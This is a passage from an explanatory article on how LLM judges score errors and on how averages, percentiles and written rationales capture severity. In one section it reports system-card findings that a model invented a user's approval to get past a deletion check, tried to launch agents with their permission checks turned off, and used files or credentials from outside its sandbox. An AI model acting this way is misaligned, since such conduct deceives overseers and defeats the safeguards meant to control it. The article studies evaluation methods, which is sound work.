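where q is the number of errors and m the number of characters in the correct text. In one line of 35 characters, a system made six errors, so its CER was 6/35 = 0.171. Two of them, a lower-case letter and an extra space, did no damage. The six severities added up to 1.90, so semCER was 1.90/35 = 0.054. An LLM judge reads the whole line and rates how far each error would keep a reader from noticing and repairing it, on five levels. The severity is the judge's expected score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

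The same substitution can be harmless in one line and serious in another. In Vietnamese, replacing ấ with á turns the word for "being" into the word for "worthy", an error readers could correct from the rest of the sentence. In a folk tale, it turns the heroine's name, Tấm, into Tám, which is also a common name, so readers could not correct it.

Nguyen and Zang then asked people to choose between two transcriptions in cases where CER and semCER disagreed. Readers' choices matched semCER in 71% of English pairs, 78% of Chinese pairs and 79% of Vietnamese pairs. They matched normalised CER, a stronger version that ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation, in 58%, 60% and 80%. But for grading whole transcriptions, normalised CER did as well as semCER or slightly better. In English, its correlation with readers' ratings was 0.93, against 0.89 for semCER.

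Sorting errors by severity was better for finding the ones that need correcting than sorting them by their contribution to CER. The top 10% by severity contained 81–92% of the damage that readers' own top 10% contained, compared with only 29–55% for the top 10% by contribution to CER. But because semCER adds up the severities, it has the same weakness as any other total, and four errors of severity 0.25 count the same as one of severity 1.

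### Do models find the same flaws severe?

All of this depends on the judge recognising which flaws are severe. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, using descriptions of photographs. They changed one Chinese character in each description to make the person's age, gender, clothing type or clothing colour wrong. In the main experiment, 25 students rated 32 such descriptions of eight images on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated each description twice, once next to the photograph and once next to a correct description. GPT-4o and Doubao did the same task. These are the estimated average scores with the photograph in view.

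| Error | Students | GPT-4o | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of clothing | 53 | 59 | 35 |
| Age | 53 | 46 | 39 |
| Colour of clothing | 33 | 48 | 29 |
| Gender | 25 | 37 | 25 |

The students scored descriptions with a wrong colour 20 points lower than those with a wrong age. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored them 2 points higher, a difference that could be chance. So GPT-4o treated the two errors as about equally bad, whereas the students found a wrong colour much worse. GPT-4o may still have noticed the wrong colours, but nobody rated a correct description, so we can't tell how much any error lowered the scores. Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, came closer to the students' order, but its highest and lowest scores for the four errors were only 14 points apart, compared with 28 for the students.

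Sun and colleagues suggest that the models have learned social norms about gender but lack the human brain's special processing of colour. Their experiment can't test that explanation. People don't have a fixed order of severity either. In the 2020 experiment by van Miltenburg and colleagues that Sun and colleagues adapted, raters found colour errors worse than gender errors. Sun and colleagues' study used eight images and models that newer ones have since replaced, so it mainly shows that a model can notice an error and still weigh it differently from people. It is weak evidence of how large that difference is today.

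### Scoring severity directly

The students and models in that experiment rated the quality of a description, and they may have understood quality differently. An obvious solution is to have them rate severity instead, as Apollo Research does for AI agents. Its score leaves out the merits of an agent's work, so they can't offset a disaster. On such a scale, the two good points in the fever answer wouldn't hide the dose.

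Scoring a reply only on the severity of its flaws shows how severe they are within an item, but it can favour useless replies. A blank reply contains no dangerous advice, so it would score better than a helpful answer with one small mistake. Anyone who also cares about usefulness needs a second score for it.

When the scale defines severity, models and people rank errors fairly similarly. For single errors in transcriptions, the severities in Nguyen and Zang's study correlated with readers' ratings at 0.81 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.66 in Vietnamese. For factual errors, Wang reports correlations of 0.77 to 0.80 between each human expert and the LLM judges.

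The scores were less accurate. An expert checked 340 answers that Wang's judges had scored 2, meaning a moderate error, and thought a third of them deserved 0 or 0.5. Some were correct but full of caveats, and others used a near-synonym, such as "emperor" where the reference answer had "king". In a separate pilot with 100 answers, the judges gave 11 answers a score of 2.5 or more, but a human rater gave only two of those 11 such a score. Wang reports that the judges caught every severe error in the pilot, but there were only two. The nine false alarms would make severe errors look more than five times as common as they were.

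The results also depend on what the rubric counts as severe. Wang's scale and Nguyen and Zang's scale both suit their purposes, but neither measures harm. The top score on Wang's scale is for invention, so a made-up book could get a 4, while a wrong claim at the centre of an answer gets a 3. The overdose in the fever answer would probably get a 3 or less, although it could kill someone. Nguyen and Zang's scale measures whether a reader can spot and repair the error. A wrong digit may be impossible to spot in either a page number or a dose, and both errors would then get the same severity.

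Judges also aren't interchangeable, even when they use the same rubric. On Apollo Research's scale, GPT-5.5 gave the agent that changed live data a 7, while Sonnet 4.6 gave it a 2. Apollo Research found that nine of its judge models were rarely worth using alone, because other models did better.

Even when a scale measures severity, averaging scores across items can hide how severe individual flaws are. Chatbots A and B were already scored on severity, and their averages were still equal. Giving the worst errors more weight would separate them, but someone has to choose the weights.

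### Averages, percentiles and counts

Several other summaries show a difference between the two chatbots without using weights. The 95th percentile in the table is the severity of the 95th answer when all 100 are ranked from mildest to worst.

| Summary of 100 answers | Chatbot A (twenty errors of severity 1) | Chatbot B (five errors of severity 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean severity | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 95th percentile | 1 | 0 |
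| 99th percentile | 1 | 4 |
| Worst answer | 1 | 4 |
| Mean of the worst 5 answers | 1 | 4 |
| Share with severity 3 or more | 0% | 5% |

The 95th percentile makes B look better because B's five disasters all fall just above it. A percentile doesn't measure how bad the cases above it are, so it has to be high enough to reach the rare ones. The worst answer's score will always reflect a disaster in the sample, but it is a single score, which may be a judge's mistake, and that score tends to get worse as the sample grows. The mean score of the worst few answers is steadier.

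Counting the answers above a severity threshold is the easiest method to explain, and an ordinary confidence interval shows how uncertain the result is. For example, five severe answers in 100 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 11%. But every answer above the threshold counts equally, however severe it is, and answers just below it don't count.

*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to estimate the probability that each of a model's answers to 700 harmful requests was harmful. Its main result is the share of answers that scored above 0.4, and it also reports seven percentiles of the scores, from the 10th to the 99th. The scores estimate how likely an answer is to be harmful, not how severe the harm would be, so the answers at the 99th percentile aren't necessarily the most dangerous.

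No summary can include a case that never came up in the test. If one answer in 1,000 is disastrous, a test of 100 answers will contain none about 90% of the time. After n answers without a disaster, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is still about 3/n. A developer could search for prompts that cause disasters, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that this changes the mix of prompts, so the results no longer show how often disasters happen in ordinary use. The paper's method searches for severe answers and then estimates how likely ordinary prompts are to cause them.

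Even one prompt can produce a safe answer nearly every time and a harmful one very occasionally. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a harmful answer using a deliberately unsafe version of the model. An LLM judge still has to decide which outputs are harmful, and when harmful outputs are rare, its mistakes can outnumber them. If 100 answers in a million are harmful and the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, it will flag about 1,000 safe answers along with the 100 harmful ones.

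Some researchers try to forecast failures by scoring each test input for how close it came to causing one. The highest scores indicate how bad the worst cases in real use might be. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains models so that these forecasts become more accurate, but warns that a forecast will be too low if the test lacks some rare kind of input. Wang's prediction failed in a similar way. For 17 of the 21 models, estimates from easy questions put the number of severe errors on hard questions too low, because hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity.

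### How a system card treats rare cases

Developers of large models face the same choice when they publish a system card, a report on how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, uses both averages and counts. In its automated audit, another model put Mythos 5.1 through about 4,100 simulated sessions designed to reveal bad behaviour. A judge model then scored each session out of 10 on several dozen traits, such as deceiving users or helping with fraud. The charts show each trait's average across all sessions.

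According to the captions, a lower number means a lower "rate or severity" of the behaviour, but the average can't show which of the two is lower. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average would be 1.09 if 41 of 4,100 sessions scored 10 and the rest scored 1, but also if 369 scored 2 and the rest scored 1. The judge also scored nearly every session for every trait, including traits that had little to do with the scenario, which lowers the averages further. Anthropic says the scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing models. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* gives similar advice to users of Petri, a tool for running such audits. The advice is sensible, but two models with equal averages can still differ as much as chatbots A and B.

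Anthropic also notes that some very low averages mostly reflect how readily a model gives slight help with something harmful, not how severe the harm would be.

The card reports rare cases separately, as rates and as descriptions of what happened. Monitoring of the model's use inside the company found that it got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its replies. In one case, a safety check required the user's approval before a deletion, and the model made up a quotation from the user. In fewer than 0.001% of replies, it tried to start other agents with their permission checks turned off. During external testing, it once read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic rated this incident low in severity, partly because the model hadn't hidden what it did or altered anything outside the test.

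Readers can judge the severity of the behaviour from these descriptions, but not from the averages. The audit alone might well have missed such behaviour. If it occurred in 0.01% of sessions, there would be about a two-in-three chance of finding no case in 4,100 sessions, although sessions designed to provoke bad behaviour should produce more of it than ordinary use. Anthropic accepts that some behaviours are too rare to measure with any feasible number of sessions, and regards this as a permanent limit of such tests.

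Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, shows why a good average isn't enough. *Section 4a*, which summarizes part of the model's system card, quotes Anthropic as saying the model was the best-aligned it had released but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It took bad actions less often, but its greater abilities meant that each could do more harm. Anthropic included separate case studies of destructive and reckless actions in the card.

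For the next model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic published a count of cases above a threshold. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of them impossible to solve without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. These figures are much easier to interpret than an average score, but they count reading a stray file the same as using a stolen password.

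## Does a written rationale say more than the score, and does it match it?

A written rationale usually contains more information than a score, and usually supports the verdict it accompanies. But a judge can describe a flaw correctly and still deduct far too few points for it, and even a rationale that matches the score may not be what produced it.

The bus contract with no price in it got a 3 out of 5 earlier. As an invented example, suppose the judge had also written, "Clause 4 lets the operator cancel evening routes without notice, which would strand hospital staff. That matters less if the council keeps its night taxi scheme. I found no price, so I can't tell whether the council can afford the contract. I would support it at under £2 million a year." Unlike the score, this rationale shows the council what the flaw is, where to find it, when it matters, what the judge is unsure about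 and what would change the verdict.

Written rationales take far longer to analyse than scores, though. A thousand rationales of 100 words each would take about seven hours to read. They also can't be averaged. To count how many mention safety, someone has to choose categories and sort the rationales into them, a process researchers call coding.

Sorting rationales into categories also discards information. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether programs met their written requirements, then classified the models' reasons for rejecting correct programs into 12 categories. They assigned each rationale to a single category based on its main reason, so the totals omit any other reasons it gave.

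### Does the text help to predict human scores?

One way to test whether a rationale holds extra information is to see if it improves a prediction of what people would say. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, did this with two small judge models, Prometheus and Llama 3.1 8B. Their method leaves the judge unchanged and adds a regression, a formula fitted to past examples:

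1. The judge writes a rationale e and gives a score b.
2. A model converts the rationale into a list of 4,096 numbers, φ(e), called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The regression predicts the human score as f = θ · φ(e) + βb + c. It multiplies each number in the embedding by its own weight in θ, adds up the results, and then adds the judge's score times β and a constant c.
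4. Training on items that people have scored chooses the weights that make the squared errors small. A penalty on large weights keeps the formula from fitting chance patterns in the examples.

Suppose the embedding had only one number, which is 1 if the rationale mentions a danger and 0 if it doesn't. With a weight of −4 on that number, a weight of 0.8 on the score and a constant of 1, a score of 7 would become 0.8 × 7 + 1 = 6.6 if the rationale mentioned no danger and 2.6 if it mentioned one. The regression would then have corrected the fever answer's 7 to 2.6 because the judge's rationale mentioned a danger. The numbers in real embeddings don't have such clear meanings.

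Sahoo and colleagues trained the regression on 859 summaries of online posts, which people had rated from 1 to 7, and on 2,030 chatbot answers rated on a five-point scale. With Prometheus as the judge, the mean squared error fell from 6.35 to 2.63 on the summaries and from 2.23 to 1.43 on the chatbot answers.

Most of these gains have nothing to do with the rationales. The researchers report how many items got each human score, which is enough to calculate two simpler alternatives. The first gives every item the average human score without using the judge, so its mean squared error is the variance of the human scores, σ². The second uses only the judge's score, scaled and shifted to fit the human scores as well as possible. Its error is σ²(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores.

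| Prediction | Squared error, summaries | Squared error, chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus's own score | 6.35 | 2.23 |
| The average human score for every item | 2.87 | 1.56 |
| Prometheus's score, rescaled | 2.58 | 1.50 |
| Regression on rationale and score | 2.63 | 1.43 |

On the summaries, rescaling the score would have done at least as well as the full method, so the rationale added nothing detectable. Prometheus was using the scale badly. The prompt described only scores 1, 4 and 7, and Prometheus gave one of those three more than 99% of the time. It gave 27% of the summaries a 1, compared with 4% for people. On the chatbot answers, the rationale seems to have helped slightly. The regression also raised the ranking agreement with people on those answers from 0.15 to 0.24, while on the summaries the agreement fell from 0.32 to 0.29.

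A test with pairs of answers provides better evidence. In each pair, one answer was good and the other was fluent but contained a serious planted error. The judge scored and explained each answer separately. A second regression then used the two scores and the difference between the two embeddings to predict which answer was better. It chose correctly in 78% of pairs with Prometheus and 80% with Llama, compared with 65% and 62% for the scores alone. Rescaling can't explain this gain, because stretching a scale never changes which of two scores is higher.

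Most of the useful information in the embeddings came from the text the judge wrote. The embeddings came from the judge's own final layer, so they might also have contained information that it never put into words, but accuracy on pairs dropped only a little when Sahoo and colleagues used a separate small model to make them. The judges had often written something that distinguished the flawed answer, although their scores didn't reflect it.

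The regression may have learned what rationales about this kind of planted error look like, which would make it less useful elsewhere. On another set of pairs, labelled with GPT-4's rankings, the same method raised Prometheus's accuracy from 63% to 71% but left Llama's almost unchanged.

### Similar ratings, different concerns

Two reviewers can give a paper the same score for different reasons. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 Pro with experts who had reviewed 60 working papers in economics and social science. The reviews came from The Unjournal, which pays for evaluations and publishes them. Its reviewers rate a paper as a percentile on seven criteria, give a 90% interval for each rating and write a critique. GPT-5 Pro got the same guidelines and the paper's PDF in a single prompt.

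GPT-5 Pro's ranking of the papers by overall quality agreed with the experts' rankings at least as well as those rankings agreed with one another. This is the right standard, but it can be easy to meet when experts disagree as much as these did. The model's ratings clustered towards the middle of the scale. Its critiques covered some criteria better than others, and it found some of the experts' concerns but missed others.

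An editor who wants a rough ranking of papers might reasonably use GPT-5 Pro as an extra reviewer, but can't tell from its ratings whether it found the problem that worried the experts. The model isn't necessarily wrong when it misses an expert's concern, since experts can raise weak objections and overlook real problems.

The critiques matter because authors can act on them. Klotzbücher and colleagues tracked 57 of The Unjournal's evaluations and found that 16 papers had a formal written response from their authors. At least five showed clear signs of substantial revision in response to the feedback.

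### The right flaw at the wrong price

*RealMath-Eval* shows that a judge can find a flaw in an answer and still score it inaccurately. The researchers collected 224 answers that high-school students wrote in mathematics exams. Four recent models compared each answer with a marking scheme, wrote out their reasoning and then gave a score.

In one case, a student had to simplify a trigonometric function and then prove things about it. The student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x, so the rest of the answer was about the wrong function. The expert gave the answer 2 points out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro gave it 11, even though its written rationale identified the line, described the substitution as a major error and gave the correct formula. The rationale also noted that the wrong function has the same minimum as the right one on the interval in question.

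Gemini's rationale also explains its score of 11. Gemini gave credit for the later steps because they followed logically from the earlier mistake. Many teachers do the same, but the experts' marking scheme did not allow it. The rationale and the score are consistent, and Gemini and the experts disagree about how many points to deduct for the error. As with Sonnet 4.6's low harm score for the coding agent, only the rationale shows that the judge had seen the problem. A teacher who read the rationale could remove the credit for the later steps.

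In another case, a student had to prove that a sequence was geometric, meaning that each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number. The student checked only the first few terms and later made mistakes in a sum. Gemini identified both problems but took off only one point for the missing proof and three for the sum. It gave 10 points out of 14, and the expert gave 5.

The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often a judge names the key error and then scores too high. The overall figures suggest that disagreements about severity are common. Gemini's score differed from the expert's by at least two points on 64 answers (29%), and in 26 of those the main disagreement was over how heavily to penalise an error. People agreed with each other much more closely. When a second person marked 50 of the answers using the same scheme, 82% of the scores matched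 exactly and none differed by two points or more.

The researchers also tried showing the judges two marked answers to the same problem before each new one. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus, the two most accurate judges, still gave the same score as the expert less than 40% of the time. A more explicit rule, such as "award no points for steps that depend on an earlier error", might work better, because it would state the penalty directly.

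Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, looked for a similar pattern in language teaching. Seven older models and an experienced rater scored 30 emails by American students of Chinese, and the researchers measured how similar each model's rationale was to the rater's. The rationales were generally slightly more similar when the model and the rater gave different scores, although they should have been less similar if different scores came from different reasons. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average similarity was 0.57 when the scores matched and 0.62 when they were one point apart, on a measure where 1 means identical.

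This would fit a judge and a person who notice the same things and weigh them differently, but the measure is too crude to show that because it mostly reflects whether two texts discuss the same topics. The researchers also removed common words before comparing the rationales, using a standard list that includes "not", so "coherent" and "not coherent" would have looked the same.

### When the reasons contradict the verdict

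Jin and Chen looked for outright contradictions between models' verdicts and their explanations. They used more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct program and one containing a bug. In two of their three prompts, the models had to explain their verdicts. GPT-4o then decided whether each verdict and explanation supported each other, without judging the program itself. The table divides the contradictions by direction.

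| Model | Contradictions | Rejected, but reasons favourable | Accepted, but reasons unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 93% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | 12% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 27% | 73% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 158 | 28% | 72% |

The fifth model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, contradicted itself in both directions about equally often. Each model judged more than 1,400 programs under two prompts, giving at least 2,800 verdicts, so the contradiction rates were about 2% for GPT-4o and 5% for Gemini and Mistral. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because one prompt asked for reasons only when the model rejected a program. GPT-4o also checked its own explanations and may have judged them too leniently.

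Even a 5% contradiction rate matters if a company acts on the verdict alone. When Gemini's verdict and explanation conflicted, it had usually approved a program and then described a fault in it. A system that stored only the "yes" would have accepted the program. Such a conflict is a good reason to have a person check the program, though it doesn't show whether the verdict or the explanation was right.

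Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested whether the form of a verdict affects how well it matches the written reasons. Two judge models, with 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, assessed medical and scientific answers against one criterion at a time. They gave a short critique and either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. A larger model then decided whether the critique supported the verdict.

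True-or-false verdicts matched their critiques more often than ratings did in seven of the eight combinations of two judges, two fields and two models that wrote the answers. This is to be expected, because "false" fits any critique that identifies an unmet requirement, while a rating also has to reflect how much of the criterion the answer met. If an answer covers most of the important side effects according to the critique, a 7 fits but a 2 doesn't. The auditor counted a rating as a match even if it differed slightly from the one the auditor would have given.

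Verdicts also matched their critiques better when the judge gave the verdict first, again in seven of eight settings. A critique written after the verdict can't have produced it, so the better match is no reason to trust these critiques more. It only shows that the judges were good at defending a verdict they had already given.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A model can reach a correct verdict and still give the wrong reason for it in its rationale. For programs that models had rightly rejected, Jin and Chen compared each rationale with two labels, one for what went wrong when the program ran and one for the type of bug, such as a missing step or a wrong value. The rationales matched the label for what went wrong in 91% to 100% of cases, but the label for the type of bug in only 38% to 75%, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

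The lower figures probably make the models look worse than they were. In Jin and Chen's own example of a wrong diagnosis, a program counts the digits of a number by removing them one at a time. It should stop when the number reaches 0, but a bug makes it stop at 12. The model identified the faulty condition and explained that the loop should continue until 0, which is all a programmer needs to know. The explanation still counted as a mismatch because the model described the problem as missing logic, while the label was for a wrong value. Some of the other mismatches may be equally harmless.

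*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether judges gave substantive reasons for their correct verdicts. Seven judges chose between two answers, one of which contained a planted error, and briefly explained their choices. Another model then checked whether each explanation identified the error or another relevant difference, or merely restated the verdict. On a set of difficult pairs, the share of correct verdicts with a substantive reason ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

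The ranking of judges is close to meaningless. The 95% interval runs from 11% to 78% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 25% to 100% for GPT-4o-mini, as expected from samples of only 4 to 13 explanations per judge. The researchers call the measure exploratory. The model that checked the explanations seems to have been too strict. On 120 explanations that a person had assessed, it accepted none of the bad ones but rejected 13% of the good ones.

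The researchers also multiplied each share by the judge's accuracy, which stops a judge from looking good just because it explains its few correct verdicts well. GPT-4o-mini gave a substantive reason for 75% of its correct verdicts but was right about only 27% of the difficult pairs, so it gave both a correct verdict and a substantive reason for about 20% of them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives 0.90 × 0.86, or about 77%. These figures are as uncertain as the shares used to calculate them.

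### Did the reasons produce the score?

None of these checks can show that a rationale caused a score. A language model writes text that is likely to follow what came before, so once it has given an answer a 2, it is likely to write a criticism, whether or not that criticism had anything to do with the 2. Putting the rationale first doesn't solve this problem. The model has read the whole answer by then, and the answer's length or style may already have made a low score likely. The model may then write the kind of reasons that usually come before a low score.

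The way to find out is to change the stated reason and see what happens to the score. Suppose a judge gives the fever answer a 2 and says that the paracetamol dose is dangerous. There are two main tests:

- Correct the dose in the answer and change nothing else. If the score rises to 8, the dose mattered. If it stays at 2, something else is keeping the score down.
- Leave the answer alone, but delete the sentence about the dose from the judge's rationale and have the judge continue from there to a new score. If the score rises, the written sentence affected it.

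The tests can give different results. The judge might still give a 2 after the deletion because it can see the dose in the answer. The danger would then be a real reason for the score, although the judge didn't need to write it down. A score can also stay low after a correction because a second serious flaw in the answer is enough to keep it low. Scores vary from run to run, so each version needs several runs.

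A third test is to change something that the rationale doesn't mention, such as the order of two answers or the author's name. If the verdict changes and the new rationale still refers only to quality, the rationale omits a cause of the verdict.

Jin and Chen's pairs of programs amount to a large version of the first test, because each correct program is the faulty one without its bug. When GPT-4o had to give its reasons, it rejected every faulty program in one set of tasks, but also 58.5% of the correct ones, so removing the bug didn't change the verdict in more than half of the tasks. On a larger set, it rejected all the faulty programs and 74% of the correct ones. Where it rejected both programs in a pair, GPT-4o may have described the bug correctly, but it would have rejected the program even without the bug.

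### Forced ratings and free answers

The difference between a number and a text matters most when researchers want to know what a model itself thinks. Many have given models opinion surveys written for people. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) examines a popular one, the Political Compass Test, which asks people how far they agree with 62 political statements and offers no neutral option. Most earlier studies had forced the models to choose one of the options. Röttger and colleagues found that models gave different answers when they could respond freely, and that their forced answers also depended on how the prompt forced the choice.

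Those models are now old, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva's 2026 study of everyday quarrels shows that a prompt's format can still change a model's verdict.

A forced choice can mislead. In an invented example, researchers ask a model 100 times whether it agrees that rent control does more harm than good. When it has to choose, it disagrees 70 times and agrees 30 times. When it can answer freely, it disagrees 20 times, agrees 5 times and explains 75 times that the answer depends on the city and the policy. Reporting that the model "disagrees 70% of the time" would be accurate for the forced format but would not describe well what users would read.

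Researchers have to code free answers, and the result depends on how they do it. If they leave out the 75 answers that take no side, the model appears to disagree 80% of the time, which is even more one-sided than the forced result. If they count those answers as neutral, the model appears to have no firm view. It is better to report how many answers agree, disagree and take no side, along with the forced result if there is one. The free answers are a better guide than the forced choices to what the model will tell people who ask for its opinion, but not to what it will do in a system that accepts only "agree" or "disagree", where the forced choices are more useful.

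## Does writing the reasons first make the score more accurate?

Writing the reasons first tends to make a verdict more accurate when the judge has something to check, such as a calculation, or has to choose between two answers. When the judge scores answers and the researcher uses expected scores, writing a short explanation first often makes them less accurate.

Some of the studies behind these findings measure agreement with people's scores. Others measure accuracy (how often a judge picks the answer a benchmark labels as better) or consistency (how often it picks the same answer when the two swap places). A judge can improve on one of these measures without improving on the others.

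### Before or after the score

A prompt can ask for a score alone, a score followed by an explanation, or an explanation followed by a score. The order matters because a language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a number. The probability of each token depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written:

P(reply) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × P(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂) × …

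Here x is the prompt and t₁, t₂, t₃ are the tokens of the reply. If the score is t₁, nothing in the explanation can affect it. A judge that starts by giving the fever answer a 7 can't change that score when it discusses the paracetamol dose two sentences later. If it first writes that the dose could cause liver failure, it is unlikely to then give the answer a 7.

A score followed by an explanation is therefore nearly the same measurement as a score alone. The only difference is that the model reads the instruction to explain before it writes the score, and that instruction can change the score. This may be why Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, advised always asking ChatGPT for an explanation, although agreement with human ratings did not differ significantly between explaining before the score and explaining after it.

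*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that its judge, OLMo2-32B, agreed more with people when it gave the score before the reasons. The model scored hundreds of thousands of short texts from 0 to 2. Since the researchers needed only the scores, putting them first also cut each judgement from about 150 tokens to 10.

### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they reply, and users may see only part of it or none. This reasoning comes before the score even when the prompt asks for the score first. It also has a different purpose from a requested rationale, which is a short account for a reader. Developers typically train models to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, so the reasoning is more likely than a rationale to contain actual checking.

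A score-only test of such a model requires switching the reasoning off, which doesn't always work. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, gave six models yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. With its thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out at least one step of reasoning in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. For the five models whose thinking mode could be fully disabled, a strict instruction to give only the answer raised the share of bare answers to open-ended questions from almost zero to about 40%, but also cut accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

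Visible reasoning was rarest on yes-or-no questions, and accuracy stayed fairly stable on both yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. A score from 1 to 10 is more like a multiple-choice answer than an open-ended one, so getting a judge to reply with only a number is probably easier than getting a model to answer an open-ended question without visible reasoning. Anyone who runs a score-only test should still check that the replies contain only the score.

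### How an explanation narrows the scores

Wang and colleagues provide the main evidence against explaining first. They tested four judges on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and on the MT-Bench pairs on which all human raters agreed. The judges gave scores from 1 to 9, either immediately or after writing a brief explanation. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy, counting a tie as half correct.

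Judges using expected scores were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. The comparisons cover four judges, two ways of scoring (one answer per prompt or both together) and five sets of pairs. The table gives the overall accuracy on RewardBench when judges scored one answer per prompt.

| Judge | Printed score, explanation first | Printed score, no explanation | Expected score, explanation first | Expected score, no explanation |
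|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

Dropping the explanation helped the three small judges far more than GPT-4o, whose printed scores were slightly better with the explanation. On average, dropping it added 6.5 percentage points with expected scores and 1.4 with printed scores.

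Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to a narrower spread of scores. Once the judge has written one line of reasoning, it puts most of the probability on the score that fits that reasoning. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation of the score distribution fell from about 0.8 points without an explanation to 0.3 with one. The narrower spread removes much of the expected score's advantage over the printed score.

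A standard formula separates the two sources of spread. If S is the score and R is the explanation,

Var(S) = E[Var(S | R)] + Var(E[S | R])

The first term is the spread of scores after a given explanation, averaged over explanations, and the second is how much the expected score varies between explanations. Reading the probabilities after a single explanation leaves out the second term.

Suppose a judge is equally likely to praise a short story's plot and then give the story a 7 or an 8, or to criticise its dialogue and then give the story a 4 or a 5. The expected score over both explanations is 6, with a variance of 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.6. After a single explanation, the expected score is either 7.5 or 4.5 and the standard deviation is only 0.5. A second story with an expected score of 6.5 should beat the first, but it will lose whenever the judge happens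 to praise the first story's plot.

Averaging the scores from several explanations would bring back the lost variation, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this. They used one explanation per judgement and one explanation prompt for each format. Narrowing can also help. They cite earlier work in which it improved numerical reasoning, where there is one right answer and the discarded alternatives are mostly mistakes.

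A related test with GPT-4o gave a similar result. When ranking six answers to a prompt, the model got 70% of the pairs right if it wrote the list directly and 62% if it first compared the answers two at a time. It apparently made mistakes in the comparisons and then carried them into the list.

### Choosing between two answers

The results change when the judge only names the better of two answers. In the same study, with judgements based on the probabilities of the two choices, Llama 3.1 8B got 74.2% of the RewardBench pairs right after an explanation and 68.6% without one. Prometheus 2 7B got 69.7% with an explanation and 48.8% without, which is no better than chance. GPT-4o was again the exception and did slightly better without an explanation (90.5%) than with one (88.6%). A small model that must name the winner at once has to compare two long texts before writing anything. Scoring both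 answers first breaks up that work, which is probably why the small judges did better without an explanation when they gave scores than when they only named a winner.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured consistency on choices of this kind. Thirteen judges compared every pair among six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders. A pair counted as inconsistent if swapping the order changed which answer the judge preferred. The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easy set and from a single model in the hard set.

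Without explanations, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent on the easy set, but only seven did on the hard set. Llama 3.1 8B's inconsistency on the easy set rose from 22% to 36%, and Qwen3-30B's on the hard set rose from 41% to 65%. DeepSeek-V3's inconsistency on the hard set fell from 47% to 35%.

Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models need the explanation and the best ones don't. Their figures support this only loosely. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, hardly changed on the hard set (25.0% with explanations and 24.4% without), but GPT-4o-mini, one of the least consistent, improved from 50% to 42%. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model, so it may have reasoned about the comparison in hidden text even when the prompt forbade an explanation.

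Consistency can also be misleading, since a judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect consistency score. Among the 13 judges, the more consistent ones made fewer errors on labelled pairs, but a prompt change that makes one judge more consistent may not make it more accurate.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, measured the accuracy and consistency of three small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, with their built-in thinking mode on and off. They showed the models each pair of responses in both orders. These are the accuracy figures for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters.

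| Type of pair | Thinking off | Thinking off, with a rubric | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
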